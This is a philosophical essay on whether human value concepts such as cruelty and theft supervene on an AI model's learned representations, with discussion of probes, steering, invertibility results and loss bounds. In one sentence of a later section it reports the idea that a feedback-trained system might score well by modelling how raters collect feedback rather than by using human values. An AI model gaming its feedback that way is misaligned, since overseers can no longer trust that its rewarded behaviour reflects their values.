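# Whether Human Value Concepts Supervene on the Abstractions Learned by AI Systems

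## Supervenience, multiple realizability and what AI systems learn

One set of properties, A, supervenes on another, B, called the base, when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. Philosophers use supervenience to relate facts at different levels, such as the solidity of a table and the arrangement of its atoms, or the wrongness of a lie and the circumstances in which someone told it.

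An AI model that learns from large amounts of text, images or other data acquires an internal way of representing situations, which keeps some information about them and discards the rest. We can then ask whether human value concepts, the concepts people use to evaluate, such as cruelty, fairness and goodness, supervene on the abstractions the model has learned. If they do, two situations that the model represents identically can never differ in cruelty or fairness. If they do not, two such situations could differ, and nobody could tell them apart by examining the model's internal state alone. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to get an AI system to act on human values using what it already represents.

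In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett illustrate the relation with a forger who copies an El Greco exactly, down to the position of every molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same weight and the same arrangement of colours as the original, because neither can change without some microphysical change. Weight and colour therefore supervene on the microphysical properties of the canvas. Authorship does not, because the two canvases share those properties but have different painters. Whether the copy must also be equally beautiful is more controversial.

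Bennett, in a 2025 article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, makes a similar point with a dollar bill. The shapes on the paper supervene on the arrangement of the ink, but being a dollar does not, because a perfect counterfeit has the same arrangement and is still not a dollar. Being a dollar does supervene on a wider base that includes who printed the note and where. A claim that something fails to supervene is therefore always about a particular base, and the same thing may supervene on a larger one.

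### Weak, strong and global forms

Philosophers use possible worlds to spell out "can" in the definition. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and the actual world is one of them. B(x, w) is the full list of B-properties that a thing x has in a world w, and A(x, w) is the full list of its A-properties in that world.

Weak supervenience compares only things that share a world. For every world w and any x and y in it:

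B(x, w) = B(y, w) → A(x, w) = A(y, w)

Strong supervenience also compares things in different worlds. For any worlds w₁ and w₂, any x in w₁ and any y in w₂:

B(x, w₁) = B(y, w₂) → A(x, w₁) = A(y, w₂)

McLaughlin and Bennett illustrate the difference between weak and strong supervenience with an example about assertions. If two people in the same world have asserted exactly the same propositions, either both have said something true or neither has. But it rained on Tuesday in some worlds and not in others, so two people in different worlds who assert only that it rained on Tuesday can differ in whether they have said anything true. Having asserted a truth therefore supervenes weakly, but not strongly, on what a person has asserted.

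Global supervenience compares whole worlds. Let B(w) stand for the pattern in which B-properties are spread over everything in w. Then for any two worlds:

B(w₁) = B(w₂) → A(w₁) = A(w₂)

Strong supervenience entails global supervenience, but the reverse can fail when A contains relational properties and B does not. Suppose an object is M when it has property P and something in its world has property Q. In one world, a has P and b has Q. Another world contains only c, which has P. Both a and c have P and lack Q, but only a is M, so M does not strongly supervene on P and Q. It does supervene globally, because the two worlds differ in whether anything has Q. M would also supervene strongly if the base included the relational properties that one can build from P and Q.

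Much of the literature on ethics uses a second notation, in which □ means "necessarily". Strong supervenience then becomes:

□∀x∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx & □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

In words, necessarily, anything with a property F from A also has some property G from B such that anything with G must have F. Weak supervenience lacks the inner □, so it requires only that everything with G in the same world has F. The formula is slightly more demanding than the slogan about differences. Suppose B contains just P and Q, and A contains only their combination, P-and-Q. Things can't differ in the combination without differing in P or Q, but neither P nor Q alone guarantees the combination. The formula and the slogan are equivalent once B includes every property one can form from its members with "not", "and", "or" and quantifiers.

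The necessity in supervenience claims also varies in strength. In every possible world, two spheres that differ in surface area also differ in volume. In metals, electrical conductivity varies with thermal conductivity just as reliably, but only because of a law of nature, and on most views the laws of nature could have been different.

### Covariation without dependence

All of these definitions describe a pattern of covariation. If A supervenes on B, then A is a function of B, so fixing the B-properties also fixes the A-properties. Supervenience is reflexive, because every set of properties supervenes on itself, and transitive, because if A supervenes on B and B on C, then A supervenes on C. It is also non-symmetric, meaning it sometimes holds in both directions and sometimes in only one. The area of a circle and the length of its radius supervene on each other. But even if the mental supervenes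 on the physical, the physical does not supervene on the mental, because a washing machine and a paper bag differ physically but are mentally alike, since neither has a mind.

This pattern does not imply that A depends on B. Bennett points out that the truth of 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether a certain Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because the arithmetic cannot differ at all, and so cannot differ without a difference in the shirt. The pattern also does not explain itself. Bennett quotes Simon Blackburn's 1984 remark that "what is interesting is the reason why it holds."

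Philosophers now tend to describe dependence as grounding, the relation between two facts when one obtains in virtue of the other. Most of them think this relation runs in only one direction. Reduction is also more demanding than supervenience. On one common account, it requires A-properties to be identical with B-properties, and on any reasonable account, it entails supervenience but is not entailed by it.

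### No ethical difference without some other difference

The idea entered modern philosophy through ethics. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) did not use the word "supervenience", but asked what people mean when they insist that goodness or beauty is more than a matter of opinion. He answered that they take such value to be intrinsic, meaning that whether a thing has it, and how much, depends solely on the thing's own nature. Two exactly similar things must therefore either both have the value or both lack it. Moore contrasted this with the theory that "better" means "favoured by evolution", which makes betterness objective but not intrinsic, because the same type of creature could be better in one environment and worse in another.

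R. M. Hare named the relation "supervenience" in print in *The Language of Morals* (1952), although he later recalled hearing the term in Oxford in the 1940s. Franzén's *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* quotes at length Hare's example of two pictures by the same artist, one a replica of the other. We can say that the pictures are exactly alike except that one is signed, but not that they are exactly alike except that one is good. A signature is itself a difference in paint, but anyone who knows what "signed" means knows what kind of difference to look for. People can know what "good" means without knowing what kind of difference makes one picture good and the other not, yet everyone expects there to be one.

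In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, Tristram McPherson introduces the modern thesis that there can be no ethical difference without some other difference. His first example is a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible that a second act could match this one in every other respect, including the sum, the method, the customers' trust, the use of the money and all the consequences, and yet be right. The same holds for genocide and for insulting a neighbour's hat. The general thesis explains these cases better than a long list of separate necessities does.

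Hare and Blackburn both accepted only the weak form of supervenience, in which the link between facts and values is constant within a world but may differ between worlds. Right acts could then be those that maximise happiness in one world and those that fulfil a duty in another. Franzén reports that philosophers now widely regard this as a mistake. If St Francis was a good man, then nobody just like him could fail to be good in any possible world. Hare and Blackburn resisted this stronger claim largely because they believed that all necessity comes from the meanings of words, and no description of St Francis in neutral terms entails "good" by meaning alone.

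Gideon Rosen has called the thesis the least controversial in metaethics, the study of what ethical claims are about. Some philosophers still dispute its strength, including Rosen himself, who argues that the fundamental ethical principles could have been different in a sufficiently remote possible world. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that rival theories such as utilitarianism and Kantianism are each conceivable, and so each true in some possible world. McPherson replies that someone who has forgotten plutonium's atomic number can conceive of several answers without supposing that plutonium atoms could differ in atomic number. This reply seems good, and neither objection affects the embezzlement case as long as the comparison stays within one world.

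James Klagge used the term "ascriptive supervenience" for a version of the thesis that concerns judgments rather than properties. On this version, anyone who judges two cases differently while believing them identical in every base respect makes a mistake. A person can accept this without believing that ethical facts exist, so it is useful for studying human concepts and how people apply them.

#### Identical in what respects?

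It is hard to say what the ethical supervenes on. Most writers say it supervenes on the natural properties, but they mean different things by "natural", and the claim has counterexamples on many of those meanings. For example, two possible situations might match in every natural respect and still differ ethically because of what supernatural beings do to one another in them.

"The non-ethical properties" avoids that difficulty but faces another, which Nicholas Sturgeon pressed. Suppose that goodness is pleasantness, as some philosophers have thought. Pleasantness is then an ethical property, and if two situations could differ only in pleasantness, they would differ ethically without any non-ethical difference. A thesis meant to be common ground should not have to assume that this theory of goodness is false. Using "all properties whatever" instead removes every counterexample but makes the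 thesis trivial, because an ethical difference is itself a difference in properties.

Several repairs are available. In *Anti-reductionism and supervenience*, Ridge (2007) proposed a base of properties that are either non-ethical or descriptive, so pleasantness qualifies even if it turns out to be identical to goodness. In *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, Väyrynen (2016) follows an earlier suggestion of McPherson's and excludes only moral properties that are unlike any other kind of property, and any property whose correct analysis must mention them. Either repair works for most purposes.

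The internal state of an AI model is a much narrower base than any of these, and the ethical thesis does not directly support supervenience on it. The embezzlement case is convincing because it holds everything else fixed, but two situations that a model represents identically may still differ in ways the model does not represent.

#### Thin and thick concepts

Value concepts also differ in how much they describe. Philosophers call concepts such as good, wrong and ought thin, because they evaluate an act but describe almost nothing about its character. Concepts such as cruel, generous, tactful and courageous are thick, and Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts* (2016) characterises them as combining evaluation with substantial non-evaluative description. In McPherson's example, someone may think that Sir Robin from Monty Python ought to have run away from battle, but cannot aptly call him courageous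 for doing so.

Jonathan Dancy and Debbie Roberts have used thick concepts to raise doubts about ethical supervenience. They suggest that an act's cruelty or courage sometimes explains why it is right or wrong, and that we may not always be able to explain that cruelty or courage in purely non-evaluative terms. McPherson finds the supervenience of thick concepts, if anything, more plausible than that of thin ones, because he finds it very hard to believe that someone could act bravely in one world and not in another that is identical in all base respects. Dancy and Roberts could still be right about explanation, since supervenience doesn't require that the base properties explain the evaluative ones. In a separate dispute, over what they call shapelessness, philosophers disagree about whether the things people call cruel share any pattern that can be stated without evaluative words.

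### Multiple realizability

A property is multiply realizable when things can have it through relevantly different underlying states. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger 2024) gives memory as an example. Humans remember with the hippocampus and bees with structures called mushroom bodies, which are very different kinds of tissue, and a silicon implant might one day support memory without neurons. In 1967, Hilary Putnam used this kind of reasoning to argue against the theory that each type of mental state is identical to one type of brain state. Philosophers still dispute how common multiple realizability is and what it shows about reduction.

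Supervenience requires that things with the same base properties also have the same higher-level properties. This is compatible with multiple realizability, because things that share a higher-level property can still differ in their base properties. For example, a human and a bee can both remember even though their nervous systems differ. Supervenience rules out a case where two creatures match in every base respect and only one of them remembers. The higher-level state is therefore a function of the base state, and different base states can map to the same higher-level state.

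The same holds for value concepts and AI models. Two models could represent cruelty by quite different internal states, and cruelty could still supervene on the internal states of each. Differences in how models represent a concept would therefore not by themselves count against supervenience, nor would similarities establish it.

### Activations, latents and directions

Most current AI models are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. In a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The network then passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear rule (for instance, replacing negative numbers with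 zero) and passes new lists to the next layer. In common language model designs, some layers also mix information between tokens, so that the list for "bank" is different near "river" than near "loan". The numbers that an input produces inside the network are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token.

A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. It compares the network's predictions with the tokens that follow in a vast body of text, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. After training, the weights normally stay the same, and only the activations change from one input to the next.

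A network with fixed weights is a clear example of supervenience. Later layers receive only the outputs of earlier layers, so if two inputs produce exactly the same full set of activations between one layer and the next, the network must give the same probabilities for both. Its output therefore supervenes on its activations, though different activations can lead to the same output.

Some of the information in the activations is not stated in the input. A latent is a variable that a person or a model infers rather than observes. For example, a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a rash. Similarly, when a language model processes a curt email, its activations may carry information about the writer's anger even though the word "angry" never appears. A learned abstraction is a latent that keeps some information about a situation and discards the rest. "Angry", for instance, keeps something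 about the writer's state of mind but drops the exact wording of the email.

To find latents, researchers often treat activations geometrically. If a layer produces a list h of d numbers for a token, then h marks a point in a space with d dimensions, called activation space. A direction in that space is an arrow v of length one, and the dot product measures how far h lies along it:

v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

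In three dimensions, for example, if h = (2, 1, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then v · h = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. A common working hypothesis is that networks represent many features this way, as directions that combine many activations rather than as single activations.

A linear probe is a tool for finding such a direction. To look for one for cruelty, a researcher collects descriptions of acts that people have labelled cruel or not cruel, runs the model on each and records the activations h at some layer. A standard statistical procedure then finds a list of weights w and a constant b such that w · h + b tends to be positive for the cruel acts and negative for the others. The researcher tests the probe on descriptions not used in the fitting. If it sorts these well, the activations contain information that tracks the labels and that a weighted sum can extract.

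An accurate linear probe for cruelty may have detected only something that accompanies cruelty in the examples, such as words for violence, and the model may not use the direction the probe found. High accuracy also does not establish supervenience, which allows no exceptions. If a probe is right 98 times in 100, the two errors could come from the probe or from distinctions missing in the activations. A linear probe can fail even when the activations contain the information, because they may hold it in a form that no single weighted sum can recover. For example, if a label applies when exactly one of two features is present, a linear probe on those two features will fail, even though together they determine the label completely.

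Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. While the model is running, the researcher replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the size of the change, and compares the output with and without it. If adding a supposed cruelty direction produces condemnations of acts that the output otherwise describes neutrally, the later layers respond to that direction, which a probe alone could not have established. The researcher has to choose α carefully, because a large value can produce activations unlike any that arise from ordinary text, and the output may then degenerate for reasons unrelated to cruelty.

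## What it would mean for value concepts to supervene on a model's abstractions

Let x be a situation, M(x) the latent state a model reaches when it processes x, and V(x) the human verdict on x, such as "theft" or "not theft". V supervenes on M just when, for every pair of situations x and y:

M(x) = M(y) → V(x) = V(y)

An equivalent condition is that some function g, called the readout, takes every latent state to the right verdict:

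V(x) = g(M(x)) for every x, or V = g(M) for short

If such a g exists, equal latent states must give equal verdicts, because a function has only one output for each input. Conversely, if equal latent states always give equal verdicts, we can define g by listing each latent state with its verdict. The list may be extremely long, but the definition does not require g to be short, learnable or known to anyone.

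A merged pair is two situations that a model encodes identically but people value differently. A single merged pair refutes supervenience for that model, because g would have to return two verdicts for the same state. Failing to find one, even in a very large sample, does not prove supervenience.

V also has to represent something steadier than raw reactions, such as one person's considered verdict once they know the facts. People disagree with each other, and the same person may condemn an act one day and excuse an identical one later, so raw reactions are not a function of the situation.

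A gift and a theft make a convenient test pair. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd 2009, first printed in 1996) describes how people can remove a barrier to someone else's action with just a nod. *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* (Simons) quotes Hurd's remark that consent turns "a theft into a gift". Suppose that Ben wheels away Ana's bicycle in two situations, and Ana is willing for him to keep it only in the first. On Simons's view of American tort law, consent is a willingness that the owner need not communicate, so a bystander might see no difference between the two.

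### Verdicts on cases and the identity of the concept

The claim that value concepts supervene on a model's abstractions could mean two things. It could mean that, for a fixed human concept, the model's state in each case determines the verdict, which can be written as V = g(M). It could also mean that the model's full set of latents determines which concept people have.

Simons and several other legal theorists treat consent as a state of mind or a mental act, while Joel Feinberg and others hold that the person must communicate it. Simons cites a case from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. A pool owner tells one neighbour that all the neighbours may swim, and another neighbour, who has heard nothing of this, gets in. The owner has consented if consent is willingness, but not if it requires communication to the swimmer.

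A model might encode both what the owner is willing to allow and what the owner has told the swimmer. Its state would then determine the verdict under either concept, with a different g for each. But one society could use the first concept and another the second while the model's latents stayed the same, so the latents don't determine which concept people have. Even ten independent yes-or-no latents give 1,024 possible states, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible yes-or-no readouts. Supervenience guarantees that the right readout is among them, but doesn't identify it.

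The concept's identity can also supervene on a model's latents when its verdicts do not. If people could only ever have had one concept of theft, its identity would trivially supervene on any set of latents, just as arithmetic supervenes on the colour of a shirt. This would be true even if the model represented every gift in the same way as some theft.

### Weak, strong and global supervenience for a model

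Weak supervenience compares things within a single world. For a model, the natural counterpart of a world is the training distribution, the range of situations from which its training data came. Value verdicts supervene weakly on the model's states if no two situations in that range produce the same state but call for different verdicts. They supervene strongly if this holds for any two possible situations, including ones unlike anything in the data.

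Suppose that every gift in the training data came in wrapping paper and no stolen object did. A model that encodes wrapping but not consent would have no merged pairs on its training distribution, but it would merge the two situations with Ana's unwrapped bicycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who accepts weak supervenience and denies strong supervenience must explain why the link holds within each world but not between worlds. That explanation is hard to find in ethics but easy to find for a model, because the link may come from an accident in the data. Evidence from familiar cases therefore supports strong supervenience less strongly here than it would in ethics.

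Global supervenience compares whole collections of situations, together with all the states the model produces for them. Suppose a model reads a long story, and its state at the sentence where Ben takes the bicycle doesn't record whether Ana agreed, but its state at an earlier sentence does. Two stories that differ in whether Ana agreed could then produce the same state at the later sentence but deserve different verdicts. This would refute supervenience on the state at that sentence alone, but not global supervenience, because the two stories produce different states at the earlier sentence. A researcher who examines only one token may therefore find a merged pair that disappears once the base includes the states at the other tokens.

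### Four models of the same pair

In a hypothetical set of handovers, half are gifts, half are thefts, and only consent distinguishes the two. Four imaginary models encode these handovers differently.

Model 1 stores a single digit, which is 1 if an object changed hands. Both bicycle situations get a 1, so they are a merged pair and no readout can tell them apart.

Model 2 adds a second digit for consent. The gift becomes (1, 1) and the theft (1, 0), so g can be defined using the second digit alone. This separates the pair but does not establish supervenience for theft in general. As Simons notes, agreement under an immediate threat of force is not legally effective consent. If the second digit records only whether the owner agreed, Model 2 represents a gift and a robbery at gunpoint identically.

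Model 3 encodes consent in combination with twenty unrelated facts, such as whether it was raining and whether the object was red. It stores each of these twenty facts as a digit, 1 if true and 0 if false. A twenty-first digit is 1 if an odd number of the facts, counting consent, are true, and 0 otherwise. The owner consented if the twenty-one digits contain an odd number of 1s. If the twenty facts vary like independent coin tosses, a reader who is missing even one digit learns nothing about consent from the rest.

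Model 4 gives every possible description of a handover its own arbitrary serial number, so even two descriptions that differ only by a comma get different numbers. As long as the descriptions settle whether the owner consented, there are no merged pairs. *Conditional probing*, a 2021 paper on measuring what representations contain, uses a similar example.

### Why lossless encodings make the bare claim trivial

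An encoding is lossless when no two inputs share a code. We can then work backwards from any latent state m to the input that produced it, M⁻¹(m), and define the readout as:

g(m) = V(M⁻¹(m))

Any verdict that depends on the input supervenes on Model 4's serial numbers, including whether an act is cruel and whether its description contains an even number of vowels. All of the evaluating happens in the readout, which could be a person who looks up the description and decides whether the act was cruel.

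Real language models come close to Model 4. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about design and training, a transformer (the usual design for language models) gives different prompts different final states with probability one. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have no chance of landing on. Some weights separate the two prompts, so the function is not zero for all weights. The paper also shows that a finite number of ordinary training steps cannot move the weights onto the set where it is zero.

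Their experiments were consistent with the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model they tested. They also recovered the text from the states at every token position in one layer, by trying candidate tokens until one reproduced the observed state. On 100 twenty-token prompts run through the small model GPT-2, this method recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. They conclude that hidden states, their term for activations like these, are "not abstractions but the prompt in disguise".

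Restricting M to abstractions, which by definition discard something, isn't enough to avoid the triviality. A code that dropped only the last comma of each description would count as an abstraction, and it would determine almost every verdict just as trivially.

These models are also lossless only in a limited sense, because the theorem concerns text rather than the situations that text describes. The sentence "Ben took Ana's bicycle" fits both the gift and the theft. If the model receives only that sentence, the two situations are a merged pair, even if it stores every word exactly.

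The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that, under certain assumptions, the final states of a sequence and of the same sequence with its last token repeated become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. At some length the difference falls below the computer's precision, so the readout cannot detect it and the model cannot respond to the two sequences differently. In a related test, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero, and by about 300 digits it had started answering "one". *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to eight bits, but a modest number with activations rounded to four.

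Image and audio networks provide examples closer to real merged pairs. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network, then asked people to sort the resulting images into sixteen categories. When the activations were matched at a late stage, people did little better than chance, though the network classified the images as it had the photographs. These are not merged pairs for a value concept, because the matches were approximate and the categories were kinds of object, but they show that a network can discard differences that matter to people. When the match is exact, no later stage of such a network can recover the lost difference, though earlier stages may still contain it.

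### Limiting the readout

The claim is interesting only if it limits which readouts count. Researchers who study grammar in language models ran into the same problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) examines how much information the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, carry about parts of speech. It measures this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The paper proves that if different sentences get different activations, the activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. By this measure, every model that meets this condition encodes the same amount of grammar.

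They suggested studying "ease of extraction" instead, and warned that it is hard to define. Counting a probe's layers won't do, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offered a definition that starts with a family F of permitted readouts. Each readout f in F assigns probabilities to the possible verdicts. The remaining uncertainty about V, given M, is the lowest average penalty that any permitted readout can achieve:

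H_F(V | M) = lowest average of −log₂ f(V(x) | M(x)), over all f in F

H_F(V) is the same quantity when the readout cannot see M. The usable information is the difference between them:

I_F(M → V) = H_F(V) − H_F(V | M)

In the gift and theft example, the two verdicts are equally common, so there is one bit of uncertainty to remove. The table shows how many bits each model makes usable, first with any readout allowed and then with only a weighted sum of the stored numbers, converted to a probability.

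| Model | What it stores | Any readout | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether an object changed hands | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The same, plus consent | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Twenty other facts and a check digit | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | An arbitrary serial number | 1 | Close to 0 |

Model 3 scores zero in the last column because none of its digits correlates with consent on its own. The best weighted sum gives every digit a weight of zero and assigns each verdict a probability of one half. Xu and colleagues give a more extreme example, encryption. To a reader with unlimited computing power, an encrypted message is as informative as the original, but to any realistic reader it is almost useless. Decrypting it therefore creates usable information, whereas on the classical definition, processing a message can't create information.

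The amount of labelled data also matters. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with simpler word representations that ignore context. In theory BERT could not contain less information about parts of speech, yet their estimates put it slightly lower in six of the eleven languages they tested. They attributed this to training the probes on limited data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) builds this limit into its measure, which counts information only to the extent that it can be extracted from the available data.

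The right family F depends on the purpose. A researcher with a few hundred labelled examples might allow only weighted sums, while the model itself can use any readout that its later layers can compute. But F has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise anyone who fails to find cruelty in a model can keep enlarging F until some readout succeeds.

### Determined, readable, shared and acted on

Even if V = g(M) holds, g may be complex, the model may not act on the value, and other models may encode it differently.

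Model 3 determines the verdict, but the verdict isn't easy to extract from it. *Alignment By Default*, a blog post about how AI systems might learn human values, describes a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains all the information about their values, but to use those values someone would still have to specify where they are among the molecules. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) draws the same contrast for text. Only one possible input produces a given set of hidden states, but computing that input efficiently is hard.

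Models 2 and 3 both determine the verdict but do not share a code, so a readout built for one fails on the other. A translation between them exists, but if any function counts as a translation, every pair of lossless models trivially shares a code. Feather and colleagues found that images matched to one network were often hard for both people and other networks to recognise, which suggests that each real network discards some information that others keep.

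A model can also determine a verdict without acting on it. Suppose Model 2 controls a machine that prints a receipt whenever the first digit is 1. The consent digit is easy to read, but it has no effect on what the machine does.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found a partial separation of this kind in real models. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in a moral standard, such as consent or property, or in another standard, such as etiquette or prudence. When asked which standard was at stake, 14 models ranked the human annotators' choice as most probable 81 to 92 per cent of the time. The team then removed or replaced the direction that carried this information in eight of the models, and in seven of those the preference for the morally better phrase fell by only 2 to 11 per cent. The models represented the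 kind of standard clearly, but their verdicts depended on that information only slightly and relied much more on other components.

Training can produce a similar gap. *Alignment By Default* points out that a system trained on human feedback may score better by modelling how people collected the feedback than by using a representation of human values it already contains.

If a simple readout gives the right verdict in every possible case, then the model's state determines the verdict, because the readout uses only the state. The same follows if the model's behaviour tracks the verdict without exception, since its behaviour is a function of its state. Agreement between models does not imply determination, because they could all, like Model 1, fail to distinguish the same pairs of cases with different verdicts.

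### People had values first

The formula V = g(M) can hold even if the model's state does not produce human values, because supervenience does not imply dependence. For example, within a thermometer's range, the temperature of a room is a function of the height of the mercury, but the mercury does not heat the room.

People distinguished gifts from thefts long before AI models existed, and would still do so if every model were deleted. If the verdicts do supervene on a model's latents, a plausible explanation is that people judged acts and wrote about them, and training adjusted the weights to predict what they wrote. If the human concept of theft changed after training, a model with fixed weights would still produce the same states for the same descriptions, and the old g would return verdicts that people no longer accepted.

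## The view that accurate prediction of people is enough

People's values affect what they do, say and write, so a model that left them out would mispredict people, and training would tend to correct the mistake. On one view, this guarantees that value concepts supervene on the latents of any model that predicts people well. Supporters can argue for this view by appealing to a perfect simulation of people, the transitivity of supervenience, or what a model needs to predict human text.

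### The embedding argument

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth holds that a molecule-by-molecule simulation contains people's values in exactly the way their bodies do. He then argues that any model with enough predictive power, whatever kind of model it is and however it represents the world, must also contain people's values because it has to predict people.

The same reasoning applies to single verdicts. If Ana would call one handover a gift and the other a theft, a model that does not distinguish them will predict the same verdict for both and be wrong about at least one.

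Related theorems cover agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. It also gives an algorithm that recovers this model from the agent's choices, and the recovered model becomes more accurate as the goals become more complex. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), for goals that chain n sub-goals together, the error in each recovered probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to a constant.

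Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question of merged pairs in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* They consider an agent that must work out from experience which of several environments it is in. They prove that if two environments look the same at some point but call for different actions there, an agent that performs nearly as well as possible in both must have a different probability distribution over memories in each at that point. A delivery robot that has to collect Ana's bicycle only when she is willing would therefore have to remember whether she is. But the theorem covers only differences that change which action is best. If the robot's goals never depend on consent, it can treat the gift and the theft alike without performing any worse.

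### How much a near-optimal predictor can lose

We can make the embedding argument exact for a model that predicts verdicts. Let X be the input, such as a description of an act, and let M be the state the model computes from it. V is now the verdict that some person gives, so it can vary even when X stays the same. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and its log loss is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it assigned to the verdict that occurs. The loss is 0 if q is 1, one bit if q is ½, and about 6.6 bits if q is 1/100.

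Three quantities matter:

- H(V|X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor can achieve when it sees the whole input. It is above zero when people disagree or answer erratically.
- H(V|M) is the lowest average log loss for a predictor that sees only the model's state.
- I(V;X|M) is the amount by which seeing X would still reduce uncertainty about V for someone who already knows M. By definition, it equals H(V|M) − H(V|X,M).

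Because M is computed from X, anyone who knows X learns nothing more from M, so H(V|X,M) = H(V|X). It follows that:

H(V|M) − H(V|X) = I(V;X|M)

The extra loss from seeing only M is therefore exactly the information about verdicts that M discards. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, shows that this loss is zero only if the probabilities of the verdicts are a function of M, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. If the input also determines the verdict, then V = g(M) with the same exception.

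A real model may also make poor use of its own state. If L is its actual average loss and D is the extra loss from this poor use, then:

L − H(V|X) = I(V;X|M) + D

Neither term on the right can be negative, so a model whose loss is within ε bits of the optimum has both terms at or below ε. The second term matters because a transformer's final state almost always preserves the whole prompt, which makes the first term zero even before training. A low loss is more informative than a zero first term because it shows that the model's own later layers compute a readout that gets the verdicts nearly right. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) proves the matching result for a limited family of readouts F, whose lowest achievable loss is the restricted uncertainty H_F(V|M) defined earlier.

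Log loss also rewards finer distinctions than a count of right answers does. In an example of Nikolaou's, each input contains 19 bits of information. One bit is enough to guess the more likely label every time, but getting the probabilities right takes two, because some inputs have less reliable labels than others. A model can discard the other 17 bits without increasing its loss. Similarly, log loss rewards a model for separating acts that nearly everyone calls cruel from acts that only 60 per cent of people call cruel.

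This is a strong guarantee for common situations. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the input always determines which is right. If M loses at most ε bits of the input's information about the verdict, the best guess from M is wrong in at most ε/2 of cases. With ε = 0.01, that is at most one case in 200.

### Rare cases cost almost nothing

The guarantee applies to an average, which rare mistakes barely change. Suppose a model merges a group of cases that account for one in 10,000 verdicts. People call half of these cases cruel and the other half not, and the full description of each case determines which. Someone who sees only M has one bit of uncertainty about each such case, so these cases add an average of 1/10,000 × 1 = 0.0001 bits of uncertainty per verdict. The table shows results for other numbers.

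| How often the merged cases occur | Share with the less common verdict | Cost in bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Half | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Half | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.000008 |
| Never | Any | 0 |

A training set with a million verdicts would contain about a hundred of these evenly split cases, and merging them would add about 100 bits to the total loss. If only one token in a thousand expresses a verdict, the increase averages a ten-millionth of a bit per token. Training estimates the loss from small batches of text, most of which would contain no such case, so it can't be relied on to correct the merger.

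Experiments on rare facts suggest that models fail to learn what contributes little to the loss. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. Recall began to climb once the share passed about 30 per cent, and larger models could learn from smaller shares. The researchers explain this as a knapsack problem, in which a model's limited capacity goes to whatever reduces the loss most.

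Moral distinctions may be easier to learn than these biographies, whose random details had to be memorised one by one. A model that already represents consent and threats may need few examples of robbery at gunpoint to treat it correctly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives another reason for optimism. In the paper's simplified model, a network can either represent the most frequent features without overlap and ignore the rest, or represent all of them with some overlap. The four families of language models examined resembled the second kind. Rare features may therefore still be represented, but in a form that is harder to read, although the paper mainly analyses how models fit tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand dimensions, not how they represent moral distinctions.

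Low loss on the training distribution therefore supports something slightly less than weak supervenience, because weak supervenience allows no merged pairs within the distribution. Low loss gives no guarantee for situations that never occur there.

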